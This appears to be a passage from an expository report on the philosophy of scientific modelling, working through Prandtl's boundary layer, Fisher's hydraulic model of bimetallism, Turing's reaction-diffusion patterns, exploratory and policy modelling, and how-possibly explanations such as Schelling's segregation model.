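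The full Navier–Stokes equation for $u$ has another friction term, $k\,\partial^2 u/\partial x^2$. Prandtl could drop it because the speed changes far more quickly across the layer than along it. Suppose the layer has thickness $\delta$ and the body has length $L$. The friction term that remains is then roughly $kU/\delta^2$, and the acceleration term is roughly $\rho U^2/L$. The two must be of similar size inside the layer, which gives

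$$\delta \approx \sqrt{\frac{kL}{\rho U}}$$

For water passing a one-metre plate at one metre per second, this estimate makes the layer about a millimetre thick, though a full calculation puts its edge at about five millimetres. The viscosity is tiny, but the speed falls by a metre per second within those few millimetres, which is steep enough for the viscosity to cause drag. The Euler equations leave out viscosity, so they miss this drag. The simplified equations are also much easier to solve than the original ones, because one can work along the surface from front to back.

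Prandtl used the model to explain why flows separate from walls. Towards the rear of a body, the fluid runs into rising pressure. The outer flow is fast enough to continue, but friction has already slowed the fluid in the boundary layer, so it stalls and separates from the surface in vortices. To test this, Prandtl cut a slit in a cylinder at the point where the water separated and pumped some of the slow layer out through it, which stopped the separation.

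Later work in Göttingen shows how much people could learn by manipulating the idea. In 1912 Prandtl's group measured a drag on spheres that differed greatly from Gustave Eiffel's figure in Paris, and at first they suspected that Eiffel had left out a factor of two. Eiffel repeated the tests and found that the drag coefficient drops suddenly above a certain air speed. Prandtl proposed that at such speeds the boundary layer becomes turbulent, draws in fluid from the wake and so stays attached farther around the sphere, which makes the wake smaller. If so, making the layer turbulent on purpose should reduce the drag. In 1914 he put a thin wire around a sphere to disturb the layer, and smoke showed the wake shrinking.

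Nobody had got any of this from the Navier–Stokes equations, which they couldn't solve, or from engineers' tables of measured resistance, which didn't explain the numbers. But it is less clear that the model was independent of the theory. Morrison stresses that Prandtl saw the two regions in his water tank before he had the mathematics. Eckert's account fits this only partly, because it also records that Prandtl derived the boundary-layer equations by cancelling terms in the Navier–Stokes equations. In the 1950s, mathematicians worked out a systematic way to derive such approximations from the full equations. Heidelberger prefers to call the model an autonomous agent that uses the theory rather than a handmaiden of the theory, because Prandtl first argued that the layer existed and then adjusted the equations to it.

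That describes the discovery well. Heidelberger's further claim, that the Navier–Stokes equations give no definite information about a concrete case, is too strong. When people solve the equations by computer for a simple flow, a boundary layer appears even though no one assumed it. The equations therefore already implied the layer, and Prandtl brought from outside the theory the knowledge of which terms to drop.

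### Fisher's tanks of money

Morgan's case has much weaker theory behind it. *Learning from models* (Morgan, 1999) examines two models of money by the American economist Irving Fisher, who took up economics in the 1890s, when Americans were fighting over monetary policy in presidential elections. One model is a pair of scales, with money and the speed at which it changes hands on one side and goods and their prices on the other. The other is a set of connected water tanks.

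In *The Purchasing Power of Money*, Fisher (1911) used the tanks to study *bimetallism*. Under this system, the government turns any amount of gold or silver into coin at a fixed ratio, such as 16 grains of silver to 1 of gold, and debtors may pay in either. Opponents said it could never work because of Gresham's law, by which cheap money drives out more valuable money. People who have a choice pay with the cheaper coin and hoard the more valuable one, melt it down or send it abroad.

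In the model, one tank holds gold bullion, another holds silver bullion, and a third between them holds coins. The depth of the water's surface below a fixed line represents purchasing power, so a higher surface means a cheaper metal. Each unit of water represents one dollar's weight of metal at the legal ratio. At first the coins are all gold and the silver tank is cut off. Opening a pipe from the silver tank to the coin tank represents opening the mints to silver. A movable film in the coin tank keeps the two metals apart. If silver is dearer than gold, no silver flows in, because water doesn't flow uphill. If silver is cheaper, it flows in, moves the film across and pushes gold coins out into the gold bullion tank.

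Fisher drew the tanks with irregular shapes and gave no dimensions, but an example with straight sides shows how they work. Suppose each bullion tank has a floor area of 4 and the coin tank a floor area of 2, with the gold surface 10 below the line and the silver surface 5 below it. The results depend on the size of the coin tank:

| | Floor of coin tank 18 below the line | Floor of coin tank 13 below the line |
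|---|---|---|
| Gold coins at the start | 16 | 6 |
| Silver that flows in | 12 | 10.7 |
| Gold coins left | 8 | 0 |
| Purchasing power of gold afterwards | 8 | 8.5 |
| Purchasing power of silver afterwards | 8 | 7.7 |

With the larger coin tank, the flow stops while some gold is still in circulation, and the two metals have the same value at the legal ratio. With the smaller tank, silver drives out all the gold and bimetallism fails, although the gap in value shrinks from 5 to less than 1.

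Over the following years, silver mines open because silver is now worth more, while some gold mines close. Fisher worked out that both metals can stay in circulation permanently only if silver would be cheaper when all coins were gold, and gold would be cheaper when all coins were silver. So there are always two limiting ratios between which bimetallism works. The limits are closer together for one country than for a group of countries, whose combined coin tank is bigger.

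Gresham's law gives the direction of the flow but not where it stops, and historical records of currencies mostly show that good coins had vanished. Fisher found the stopping point by giving the tanks in his hydraulic model a size. An economist could get the same result from supply and demand curves for the two metals, so the water isn't essential, but it made the question of size hard to miss.

Fisher also had to adapt the plumbing to the economics, since ordinary tanks have no film to keep gold water from mixing with silver water. In *The Technology of Analogical Models*, Morgan (1997) distinguishes "ready-made" analogies, which use an existing structure whole, from "designed" ones, which people assemble from separate features. She argues that the mismatches between an analogy and its subject are also important.

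He then estimated how long bimetallism could last, with less support. The world had about $5 billion of gold currency. He calculated that if silver production rose by $50 million a year, it would take 100 years to push the gold out, or 200 if the surplus fell steadily to zero. Based on this and some other considerations, he was fairly confident that international bimetallism, once well started, would last for many generations. The tanks show that there is a limit, but he got the number of years from a guess about silver mining.

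### Models as made objects

If people learn from a model by building and working with it, perhaps it matters less whether the model represents anything. The philosopher Tarja Knuuttila develops this idea into an *artefactual* account, in which a model is primarily an object that people make and use for a purpose. Sartori (2026), in *Representation and Artefactualism*, quotes her aim of loosening the "representational bind", the idea that models give knowledge because they represent their targets more or less accurately. Artefactualists also stress what a model is made of. For example, a reader can see at once from Fisher's tanks which way the metal will go, but needs arithmetic to work out how many years it will take.

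The best evidence for this account is the range of useful models that seem to represent nothing. A design for an unbuilt bridge has no target to represent yet. Biologists develop experimental techniques on one organism and apply them to another without assuming that the first represents the second. Physicists and engineers build very simple models as starting points, which is one of the exploratory uses of modelling.

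Knuuttila's own example involves Milton Friedman, whose argument for prediction opened this report. Friedman and his colleagues held that changes in the money supply drive the economy, and they pointed to a regular pattern in the timing of the two. In 1970 James Tobin built a model on opposite, extreme Keynesian assumptions and got the same pattern, so the pattern could not show that Friedman was right. Tobin didn't claim that any real economy worked as his model did, and Knuuttila finds it hard to identify a target for it.

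### Does learning about a target require a likeness?

Sartori defends the view that models represent their targets against the usual objection that people can't learn about a thing from an object that is unlike it in every relevant way. He favours an account developed by Roman Frigg and James Nguyen, which sets a weaker requirement than likeness. On this account, a model represents a target if it meets four conditions. The model refers to the target, and it displays certain properties. A *key* translates those properties into others, as the scale of a map converts centimetres into kilometres. The user then attributes the translated properties to the target.

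Fisher's tanks meet all four conditions. They refer to the monetary system and display depths of water, the key translates those depths into purchasing power, and Fisher attributed the result to real money. Money has no depth, so a model can represent something without resembling it in the ordinary sense. A model can also represent something inaccurately. Sartori's example is a treasure map that people read correctly, but they find no treasure at the X.

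Sartori concedes much to the artefactualists, including that the design for the unbuilt bridge doesn't represent anything. But he disagrees with them about Tobin's model. If it had no target in common with Friedman's, it is hard to see how it could count against Friedman. Sartori proposes that the key can translate what happens in the model into a claim about what is possible, namely that a real economy *could* work this way. This seems right, because if no economy could work as Tobin's did, the pattern might still have been good evidence for Friedman. So even this model needs some connection with the world, though a much looser one than accuracy.

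A loose enough key would let almost anything represent almost anything, so we need reasons to trust the translation. Sartori accepts that when people can't check the target directly, those reasons must come from outside the model, for example from a well-confirmed theory or from agreement with other models. This need to justify each step from model to target is a milder form of the old demand that a model be like its target.

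### Measuring and reasoning

Morrison later made a stronger claim, that models can themselves function as *measuring* instruments. Her example is the use of a pendulum to measure gravity. For small swings, the acceleration due to gravity is

$$g = \frac{4\pi^2 \ell}{T^2}$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the pendulum and $T$ the time of one full swing. Real pendulums need corrections. If a one-metre pendulum swings 20 degrees to each side, for instance, the formula gives about 9.66 metres per second squared instead of 9.81, because wide swings take slightly longer. Only a more detailed model of the pendulum can supply the corrections, so nobody can get a realistic value without one.

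Boge, in *Models*, replies that something can be indispensable to a measurement without being a measuring instrument. A coffee maker would be indispensable if the only technician who could work the apparatus needed coffee first. In his view, a measurement combines physical contact with the system and inference from the results, and models belong entirely to the inference.

Boge also considers a case from the philosopher Wendy Parker, in which a thermometer slightly cools a small cup of tea and a computer simulation corrects the reading. Parker held that the simulation's result can be a measurement outcome. Boge objects that measurement requires the tea to cause a change in an instrument, and the tea causes no change in the simulated process. The tea may be responsible if the thermometer behaves oddly, but odd behaviour in the simulation must come from the model, the program or the machine.

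Particle physics is a harder case for Boge, because researchers there adjust simulation models to data much as they calibrate detectors, and for the same purpose of reducing error. He answers that the two can share a purpose and still do different jobs. Reducing the error from a detector's limited resolution requires building smaller cells, while reducing the error from a poor model requires thinking of a better one.

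Boge calls models *cognitive* instruments. They help people understand and draw inferences, and can do so while being wrong about a great deal. The model behind the ideal gas law misdescribes how molecules interact, yet engineers use the law successfully. An astrologer's model of the world may satisfy people just as much, but that satisfaction isn't legitimate because the model's predictions fail.

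His argument works against the claim about measurement, because a simulation can't register a fact about the tea that nobody has entered. But it does little to weaken the 1999 account, which called models instruments of investigation in a broader sense. Prandtl's model didn't measure anything, but it gave him a reason to pump the slow layer away and see whether the flow would stay on the wall.

### What remains of the mediator view

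The claim about construction holds up best. Both Prandtl and Fisher needed something that neither their theory nor their data supplied, and they learned from their models partly because they had to supply it themselves. A model's independence from theory often comes from how people found the model, and may disappear once somebody derives it from the theory, as happened with the boundary layer. A model can be useful without representing anything, but it has to represent a particular target if someone wants to draw a conclusion about that target from it.

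The mediator view is less useful for telling good additions from bad ones when they come from outside both theory and data. In Hodges's example, a programmer had to grade terrain before a computer could slow troops down on it. Those grades were as independent of theory and data as Prandtl's layer. But Prandtl tested his layer by pumping it away and watching the flow return to the wall, whereas nobody had tested the grades.

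## What do exploratory models explore?

Prandtl had a sound theory of fluids and a definite thing to model, the flow next to a wall. Many other modellers lack a workable theory, or do not know whether their scattered observations belong to a single phenomenon. Gelfert (2018), in *Models in Search of Targets*, calls research at this stage exploratory and argues that exploration should count as a core function of models, alongside explanation, prediction and representation.

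### Four exploratory uses

Gelfert describes four exploratory uses, and one model can serve several of them. The least ambitious is to give an inquiry a starting point. Early models of road traffic borrowed from the physics of fluids and explained little. In 1953 the engineer Louis Pipes tried modelling how each driver responds to the car in front:

$$x_{n-1} = x_n + d + Tv_n + l_{n-1}$$

Here $x_n$ is the position of a car and $x_{n-1}$ that of the car ahead, $d$ is the gap between them at a standstill, $v_n$ is the following car's speed, $T$ sets how much the gap grows with speed, and $l_{n-1}$ is the length of the car ahead. Suppose $T$ is one second, the standing gap is 2 metres and cars are 4.5 metres long. At 20 metres per second each car takes up 26.5 metres of road, so a lane carries about 2,700 cars an hour, and that number cannot exceed 3,600 at any speed. The equation ignores overtaking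 and much else, but later modellers refined it into a family of car-following models.

Gelfert illustrates two more uses with the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(a - \alpha y), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = y(\beta x - b)$$

The $x$ prey breed at rate $a$ and die when they meet predators. The $y$ predators die at rate $b$ and breed faster when there are more prey. From almost any starting point, both populations rise and fall indefinitely, with the predators lagging behind. It wasn't obvious that smooth equations would work, because they allow values such as 1.33 lynx, while real animals come in whole numbers. The model is a *proof of principle* that such equations can reproduce the cycles. It also offers a potential explanation of the real cycles in lynx and hares around Hudson Bay, which could arise from the two species alone, without famine or disease.

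The remaining use is to reconsider the target. When a model and its target don't match, people usually change the model, but sometimes they find that the model fits a different target better. Gelfert's main example is a model by Alan Turing, which also served the other three uses.

### How diffusion can make a pattern

Turing wanted to know how an almost uniform ball of cells can turn into an animal with a definite shape. *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis* (Turing, 1952) offers only "a possible mechanism" and calls its model "a simplification and an idealization, and consequently a falsification". The model relies on diffusion, which normally removes differences, as when a drop of ink spreads through a glass of water. Turing showed that diffusion can increase differences if two substances react with each other and one spreads faster.

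His smallest example has two neighbouring cells, each containing substances X and Y. In each cell, reactions produce X at a rate of $5X - 6Y + 1$ and Y at a rate of $6X - 7Y + 1$, so X promotes production of both substances and Y slows it. When both concentrations are 1, both rates are zero and the concentrations stay constant. If nothing could pass between the cells, each would return to this balance after a small disturbance.

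Now suppose the substances can pass between the cells, X at a rate of 0.5 and Y at 4.5 for each unit of difference between them. Suppose also that, by chance, the first cell has 1.06 of X and 1.02 of Y, while the second has 0.94 of X and 0.98 of Y.

| Rate of change in the first cell | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| From reactions | +0.18 | +0.22 |
| From diffusion | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Total | +0.12 | +0.04 |

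The second cell changes by the same amounts in the opposite direction, so the cells become less alike. Diffusion carries most of the new Y into the second cell, so Y suppresses X there instead of in the first cell.

The effect depends on the unequal speeds. Let $x$ and $y$ be the amounts by which the first cell exceeds 1 and the second falls short of it. The difference between the cells is then $2x$ for one substance and $2y$ for the other, so

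$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 5x - 6y - 0.5(2x) = 4x - 6y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = 6x - 7y - 4.5(2y) = 6x - 16y$$

In the example, $x = 3y$, so the two rates are $2x$ and $2y$, and the differences grow exponentially until one of the substances runs out somewhere. If Y crossed as slowly as X, the second equation would be $dy/dt = 6x - 8y$, and every difference would die away. With these reactions, differences can grow only if Y crosses more than twice as fast as X.

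The same reactions in a long strip of tissue produce stripes. If Y again diffuses nine times as fast as X, the fastest-growing waves have a wavelength of $2\pi\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the diffusion coefficient of X, measured in the same unit of time as the reactions. Diffusion flattens waves shorter than about half this wavelength. For waves longer than about six times this wavelength, diffusion is too slow to matter, and the reactions restore the balance. The first peak forms at a random position, but the chemistry sets the spacing between peaks. *Revisiting Turing’s Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis* (Tyson, 2026) gives the general condition that the uniform state must be stable against uniform disturbances but unstable against certain uneven ones.

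### Why biologists neglected it

Biologists made little use of this idea for decades. Ball (2015), in *Forging patterns and making waves from biology to geology*, attributes this partly to the discovery of the structure of DNA in 1953, which turned attention to genes. Turing's death in 1954 also left the theory without its main proponent, as *The Turing heritage for plant biology* points out, and few biologists could solve the equations. The embryologist Conrad Waddington wrote to Turing in 1952 that the theory would best apply to spots and streaks, like those on butterfly wings and leopard skins. According to *Patterning, From Conifers to Consciousness*, Waddington considered such a mechanism "inherently chancy" and useful at most for filling unimportant spaces with mottling.

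Turing's own examples gave his model little support. He explained the number of leaves in a whorl by how many wavelengths fit around a ring of tissue. But rings and wavelengths both vary, so if petals formed in this way, seven should be about as common as five. Turing himself noted that flowers often have five petals and rarely seven. The fruit fly, which became the standard animal for this research in the late 1970s, also gave the model little support. Its early embryo has bands that look like Turing's, but biologists found that several sets of genes lay down its segments by a much more complicated process.

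Turing's theory also had a good rival, which Lewis Wolpert proposed in 1969 and which became known as the French flag model. In this model, a single substance spreads from one edge of a tissue and thins out with distance. Cells turn blue where its concentration is high, white where it is intermediate and red where it is low. A smaller tissue has a steeper gradient and still gets three stripes, whereas Turing's mechanism would give it fewer. Wolpert could also cite a lot of earlier experimental work, as *Turing pattern design principles and their robustness* observes, while Turing's paper had six references. Mathematical biologists rediscovered Turing's theory about 20 years after he published it and used computers to draw convincing animal patterns with it. However, *Studies of Turing pattern formation in zebrafish skin* suggests that most biologists were waiting for an experiment.

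They were right to wait, because many mechanisms can produce stripes. A simulation that reproduces a zebra's stripes is therefore weak evidence for any one mechanism.

### What later experiments confirmed

Chemists produced stationary Turing patterns in a real reaction in 1990, which showed that the mechanism works, though not that animals use it. Shigeru Kondo and Rihito Asai revived biologists' interest in 1995 with a study of striped angelfish. In the most telling experiment Gelfert describes, researchers used a laser to destroy the pigment cells in part of a fish's stripe. If a fixed gradient determined where stripes form, the missing piece should have grown back in the same place. Instead, the stripe below bent upwards and filled part of the gap, while keeping its usual distance from the next stripe. A suitably adjusted Turing model reproduced this regrowth, which the French flag model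 could not do.

Later work found that zebrafish stripes come from interactions between neighbouring pigment cells, rather than from two chemicals that diffuse at different speeds, as in Turing's proposal. The fish and his equations share a more general arrangement, in which a process reinforces itself nearby and suppresses itself farther away. In limbs, both models seem to be partly right. Mice that lack certain Hox genes grow more and thinner digits, as one would expect if those genes set the wavelength of a Turing pattern. Wolpert's kind of signal then seems to make the digits differ from one another.

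Gelfert concludes that people should value Turing's model as a tool of exploration, because for most of its history it would have counted as a failure if judged as a representation of any particular animal. Turing set out to explain how embryos take shape, but the best support for the model came from how fish maintain and repair their skin patterns, by a mechanism he hadn't described. A sceptic could reply that Turing had a hypothesis that nobody could test until the 1990s, but that explains only the delay, not the change in what the model was used to explain.

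### Things that don't exist and things that might

Turing's two substances might have turned out to be real, but the philosopher Michela Massimi argues that people can also explore with models of things they know to be unreal. *Two Kinds of Exploratory Models* (2022) compares these "fictional" models with models of things that may or may not exist, and claims that both kinds provide *modal knowledge*, which here means knowledge of what is possible.

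Her fictional example is James Clerk Maxwell's model of the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry electric and magnetic forces. In 1861 and 1862 Maxwell pictured it as a mass of spinning vortices with small particles between them, like idle wheels between gears. Partly for mechanical reasons, as *The double nature of Maxwell's physical analogies* recounts, he decided that the medium must be somewhat elastic. An elastic medium gives a little under strain, and Maxwell treated this movement as an extra electric current. In modern notation, it is the last term of

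$$\nabla \times \mathbf{B} = \mu_0\mathbf{J} + \mu_0\varepsilon_0\frac{\partial \mathbf{E}}{\partial t}$$

where $\mathbf{B}$ is the magnetic field, $\mathbf{J}$ the ordinary current, $\mathbf{E}$ the electric field, and $\mu_0$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are constants. The left side measures how the magnetic field circulates around a point. The new term means that a changing electric field produces a magnetic field even where no charge flows, which is why light and radio waves can cross empty space. The term was correct, although the vortices that led Maxwell to it don't exist.

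Maxwell called the model provisional, but Gelfert notes that Maxwell sometimes treated it as more real than that. Whether a model is fictional in Massimi's sense therefore depends on what people know at the time, and later evidence can change its classification.

Her other example is supersymmetry, a proposed extension of the Standard Model of particle physics. It gives each known particle a partner that nobody has yet detected. Massimi (2018), in *Perspectival modeling*, describes how physicists searched for these partners at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The minimal version of the theory has about 120 adjustable parameters, and a reduced version has 19. Even three values for each of the 19 would give more than a billion combinations to test.

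The team that runs ATLAS, one of the collider's detectors, drew 500 million combinations at random and kept the 310,327 that fitted existing measurements, such as the mass of the Higgs boson, and some theoretical requirements. Each combination specifies the partners' masses and how they decay, so it implies what proton collisions should produce. If the detector doesn't find this, physicists can rule the combination out. Massimi counts this as progress even if they rule out every possibility. The physicist Matthew McCullough makes a similar point in Symmetry's *when the universe answers with silence*, which recalls the famous experiment that found no sign of the ether.

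Ruling out combinations is progress, but excluding a theory requires ruling out a great many. The ATLAS team assumed, for instance, that the lightest partner is a neutralino, an electrically neutral particle, so their scan doesn't cover versions of the theory in which the lightest partner is something else. A failed search shows that certain particles aren't there, which leaves physicists with fewer possibilities to consider, but it doesn't show that those particles could never have existed.

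### How does anyone know that it is possible?

Ylwa Sjölin Wirling and Till Grüne-Yanoff challenged this line of argument in *The Epistemology of Modal Modeling* (2021). They argued that philosophers had collected many examples of models that supposedly show what is possible, but had paid much less attention to what justifies those conclusions. People can imagine many things that could never happen, so a coherent description of something isn't enough to show that it is possible.

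The challenge is fair, and the examples support Sartori's point that the justification may have to come from outside the model. Turing could appeal to established laws of chemical reaction and diffusion. Maxwell's extra term gained support when experimenters detected the electromagnetic waves it implied, and the vortices added nothing to that evidence. At the collider, physicists use detector data to decide which combinations to drop. In the last two cases, the model contributed by giving physicists something worth checking.

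Sjölin Wirling has since proposed an answer in *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*. Cups have broken, so we know that a similar, intact cup can break. On this proposal, a modeller builds a counterpart similar to the target in the relevant respects, sees what it does, and infers that the target could do the same. The approach suits Turing's model well, because chemists know many real reactions to compare it with. It is harder to apply to supersymmetric particles, since nobody has observed one. It also once again requires the model to resemble the target, though only in the respects that matter to the possibility in question.

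### Exploring assumptions to choose a policy

Policy analysts use the term "exploratory modelling" for a different practice, which Steven Bankes of RAND described in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993). He used the term *consolidative* for models that combine what people know about a system and can stand in for it to predict its behaviour. When people know too little to build such a model, Bankes suggested treating each run of a model as an experiment that shows what would happen if a particular set of guesses were true. Analysts run the model on many sets of guesses and look for conclusions that hold across them, or for the conditions under which a plan fails.

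The airport family can do this with their formula. Suppose they are choosing whether to allow 75 minutes or 95. The slowest combination in their ranges is 90 kilometres per hour on the motorway, 15 in town and 20 minutes for parking and walking. That takes 93 minutes, so 95 is enough for every combination. Allowing 75 minutes fails in some combinations, but only when the town speed is below about 28 kilometres per hour. The family can work this out without assuming how likely each value is, which they had to do to learn that 16 runs in 100 took longer than 75 minutes.

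Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes applied the method to a much larger problem in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They compared policies on economic growth and the environment across a very large number of simulated futures. They looked for near-term policies that would do reasonably well in most of these futures, rather than the best policy for the most likely one, and favoured policies that people could adjust as they learned more.

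The ATLAS scan uses a similar technique, running one framework with many different values. But physicists want to find out which values are real, while policy analysts hope to make good decisions without knowing that.

As with the family's Monte Carlo simulation, the results cover only the possibilities people entered. A plan that works in every run can still fail because of something nobody entered, such as a motorway closure. The share of runs in which a plan fails also isn't the chance that it will fail.

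### When exploration leads nowhere

Gelfert admits that by his weakest standard even a back-of-the-envelope sketch might count as exploratory. He relies on history and context to separate informed exploration from guesswork, but the history is available only afterwards. Feest and Devezer (2025) raise a similar problem about data analysis. They find that the usual notion of exploratory research gives no guidance for telling fruitful work from harmful work.

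Researchers have to make that judgement before they know how the work will turn out. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) suggests that a physics model deserves pursuit if it takes a radically new approach or is easy to test, even if it lacks the traditional theoretical virtues. One of its examples is the idea that dark matter consists of neutralinos. By this standard, a model that rearranges familiar ideas and has no foreseeable test is a weak candidate for pursuit, even if it is described as exploratory.

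An exploratory model fails if it never leads to a target, a test or a new question. Turing's model lacked a convincing biological target for about forty years, but well before then physical chemists were using his ideas to study how patterns form in reactions that consume energy. This gave them reason to keep working on the model long before the laser experiments on fish. His case also makes neglected models look too promising, because philosophers rarely write about the ones that biologists were right to ignore.

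## What does a model show when it shows how something could happen?

Turing described a mechanism that might shape an embryo, and it took about forty years for anyone to find good evidence that animals use something like it. Philosophers call such an account a *how-possibly explanation*. It describes what could bring something about, whether or not it did, while a *how-actually explanation* describes what did. Massimi and others hold that models can give us knowledge of what is possible, but people disagree about how much a how-possibly explanation achieves and what it takes to justify one.

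### A catch at twenty feet

William Dray, a philosopher of history, introduced the phrase to describe something more modest. In *Explaining Why and Explaining How* (Dray, 1957), he argued against the view that explaining an event means deriving it from general laws. His main example is a radio broadcast of a baseball game. The announcer says a long ball is going to hit high up on the centre-field fence, then says the fielder has caught it. Listeners who know the fence is twenty feet high can't see how he could have reached it. The explanation is that the fielder ran up the ladder of the scorekeeper's high platform at the back of the field.

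Listeners had a good reason to think that the catch couldn't have happened, and the ladder removed that reason. The explanation leaves out the fielder's motives and how often fielders catch long balls, which listeners don't need to know. Dray contrasted this with explaining *why-necessarily*, or showing that an event had to happen. He found explanations of the first kind in history books too. In 1640 the king's council decided to dissolve the Short Parliament, although the powerful Earl of Strafford opposed the idea. One historian pointed out that Strafford had arrived late at the meeting, which explains how the council could make the decision despite his opposition, though not why it wanted a dissolution.

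In Dray's examples, the catch and the ladder were both real. His explanations are limited only in that they don't show that the event was inevitable. Later philosophers applied his phrase to idealized models and contrasted "possibly" with "actually" instead of "necessarily". In this newer sense, the ladder may be a guess. A listener who says "perhaps there was a ladder" has pointed out a possibility the others overlooked, but hasn't yet explained the catch.

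### Schelling's coins

The example that philosophers discuss most is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Black and white Americans often lived in sharply separate neighbourhoods, which might suggest that most of them wanted to. Schelling (1969), in *Models of Segregation*, asked how far anyone can infer people's preferences from the pattern they produce together. Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, listed organisations' practices and specialised communication systems among the other causes of segregation, but set out to study only the part that comes from individual choices.

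*Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) describes a version that needs only coins and a sheet of paper. The modeller scatters dimes and pennies over an eight-by-eight grid, leaving some squares empty. A coin is "content" if at least a third of the coins on adjacent squares, including diagonal ones, are of its own kind. The modeller moves any discontented coin to the nearest empty square where it would be content, even if this makes other coins discontented, and continues until every coin is content.

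The process is easier to follow on a street of ten houses. Suppose each household is one of two kinds, X or O, and its neighbours are the households up to two doors away on either side. Each household wants at least half of its neighbours to be of its own kind. The leftmost discontented household always moves first.

| Move | Houses 1 to 10 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `X O X O · · X O X O` | |
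| 1 | `X · X O · O X O X O` | The O in house 2 moved to house 6 |
| 2 | `X X X O · O · O X O` | The X in house 7 moved to house 2 |
| 3 | `X X X · O O · O X O` | The O in house 4 moved to house 5 |
| 4 | `X X X X O O · O · O` | The X in house 9 moved to house 4 |
| 5 | `X X X X · O O O · O` | The O in house 5 moved to house 7 |

The O in house 2 starts with only one O among its three neighbours. House 5, the nearest empty house, would be no better, so the household moves to house 6, where two of its three neighbours are Os. Its arrival upsets the X in house 7, which was content with one X and one O nearby but now has a second O. That X moves to house 2, where it upsets the O in house 4, and so on. After five moves, all the Xs live at one end and all the Os at the other. On average, 42 per cent of a household's neighbours were like itself at the start and 92 per cent at the end, although no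 household required more than half.

If the households had asked for only a third, nobody would have moved, because every household on this evenly mixed street starts with at least that much. When coins are placed haphazardly, some are heavily outnumbered, and even a one-third rule sets off a chain of moves. Sugden ran the grid version on a computer and confirmed that sharply separated patterns tend to emerge even when the required share is low. American Scientist (2013) reports that residents who only want to avoid being in the minority end up with about 80 per cent of their neighbours of the same race.

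Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, reports that Schelling's segregation result survives a wide variety of changes to the assumptions but is sensitive to the use of a threshold. With a threshold of 50 per cent, a household with 49 per cent of its neighbours like itself is as unhappy as one with none. If contentment instead rises gradually with the share of similar neighbours, the outcome may be different. *The Schelling model of segregation*, a page that accompanies a computer version of the model, says that changing how households decide whether a new location is acceptable can also alter the outcome dramatically.

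### An unfinished explanation or a different kind?

One answer is that the coins give an early draft of a how-actually explanation. The philosopher of biology Robert Brandon held that a how-possibly explanation includes some conditions that are still speculative, and that it becomes a how-actually explanation as evidence for those conditions comes in. In *Modeling the Possible*, a collection of essays on using models to explore possibilities, Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues (2025) find that philosophers who think explaining something means describing its mechanism similarly tend to treat how-possibly models as stages on the way to the real explanation.

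This fits many working hypotheses, but it makes it hard to see why Schelling's model still interests people. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page from a researcher's notebook, calls the model extremely beautiful and profound but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation arose in America. The denial is probably too strong, but property covenants and mortgage lenders did keep black families out of white districts, whatever white residents thought of living on a mixed street. If the model were only a hypothesis about American cities, this history would be a reason to discard it.

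Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, argues that a how-possibly explanation is a separate achievement. It establishes that an explanation is possible, and a model provides evidence for that claim. He writes the two kinds of explanation as

$$p \text{ because } q \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Diamond\,(p \text{ because } q)$$

where $p$ is what we want to explain, $q$ is what explains it, and $\Diamond$ means "it is possible that". Here $p$ is that a city is divided, and $q$ is that its residents mildly prefer neighbours like themselves. The second claim can be true, and there can be good evidence for it, even if lenders and covenants divided the city. It therefore isn't an unfinished version of the first.

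Other defenders of how-possibly explanations distinguish several kinds. Patrick Forber separated accounts of how an idealized population could evolve from accounts of how a particular real population could have evolved. Only the second kind has to fit the known facts about that population. By this division, the coins model an idealized population, and a version with Chicago's map, incomes and housing laws would model a real one.

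Bokulich argues that whether an explanation counts as how-possibly or how-actually can also depend on how abstractly we put the question. Her example is tiger bush, the striped vegetation of some dry regions. Ecologists may be confident that plants help their near neighbours and take water from distant ones, but not know which physical process is responsible. They would then have a how-actually explanation at one level of abstraction and several how-possibly explanations at a more detailed one.

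According to Verreault-Julien, James Nguyen thinks the coins can give a how-actually explanation if we ask for less detail. On Nguyen's reading, the model shows that a city whose residents have weak preferences is *susceptible* to segregation, which can be true of Chicago whatever other causes are at work there. Alexander Reutlinger and colleagues disagree, because nobody knows how this tendency combines with other causes. We know how fast a feather would fall without air and how air resistance changes that, but we have no comparable rule for combining neighbours' preferences with discrimination by lenders.

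Verreault-Julien thinks each side is half right. The model can describe a real susceptibility to segregation, but it doesn't explain the actual segregation if that susceptibility played no part in it. If a fragile vase melts in a furnace, its fragility doesn't explain why it is gone. To find out whether mild preferences divided a particular city, people have to study that city.

### Two meanings of "possible"

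People use "possible" in two senses that are easy to confuse. Something is *epistemically possible* if what we know doesn't rule it out, and *objectively possible* if the world allows it, whatever we know.

In early 2021 some people developed unusual blood clots after AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling*, quotes a haematologist who suggested that the cause might be the virus used to deliver the vaccine, an additive or the production process. All three explanations were epistemically possible because nobody could rule them out. Later evidence pointed to the delivery virus. If the additives could never have caused such clots, the additive explanation was objectively impossible all along, even though it was epistemically possible in the spring of 2021.

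The reverse also happens. Sjölin Wirling gives the example that John F. Kennedy could have died of a heart attack. We know this because other people have died that way. But we also know he was shot, so his dying of a heart attack isn't an epistemic possibility for us.

The two senses of possibility need different support. Showing that an explanation is epistemically possible requires checking that it doesn't conflict with what we already know. Showing that it is objectively possible requires positive reasons to think that what it describes could actually happen. New knowledge usually rules out some epistemic possibilities, but it doesn't change what is objectively possible.

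A model can run without showing that what it depicts could happen. Suppose a programmer simulates a ball that reaches 110 per cent of its previous height on each bounce. The program works perfectly, and after ten bounces a ball dropped from one metre rises to about 2.6 metres. The assumptions are consistent with one another, but no real ball could do this unaided because it would violate the conservation of energy.

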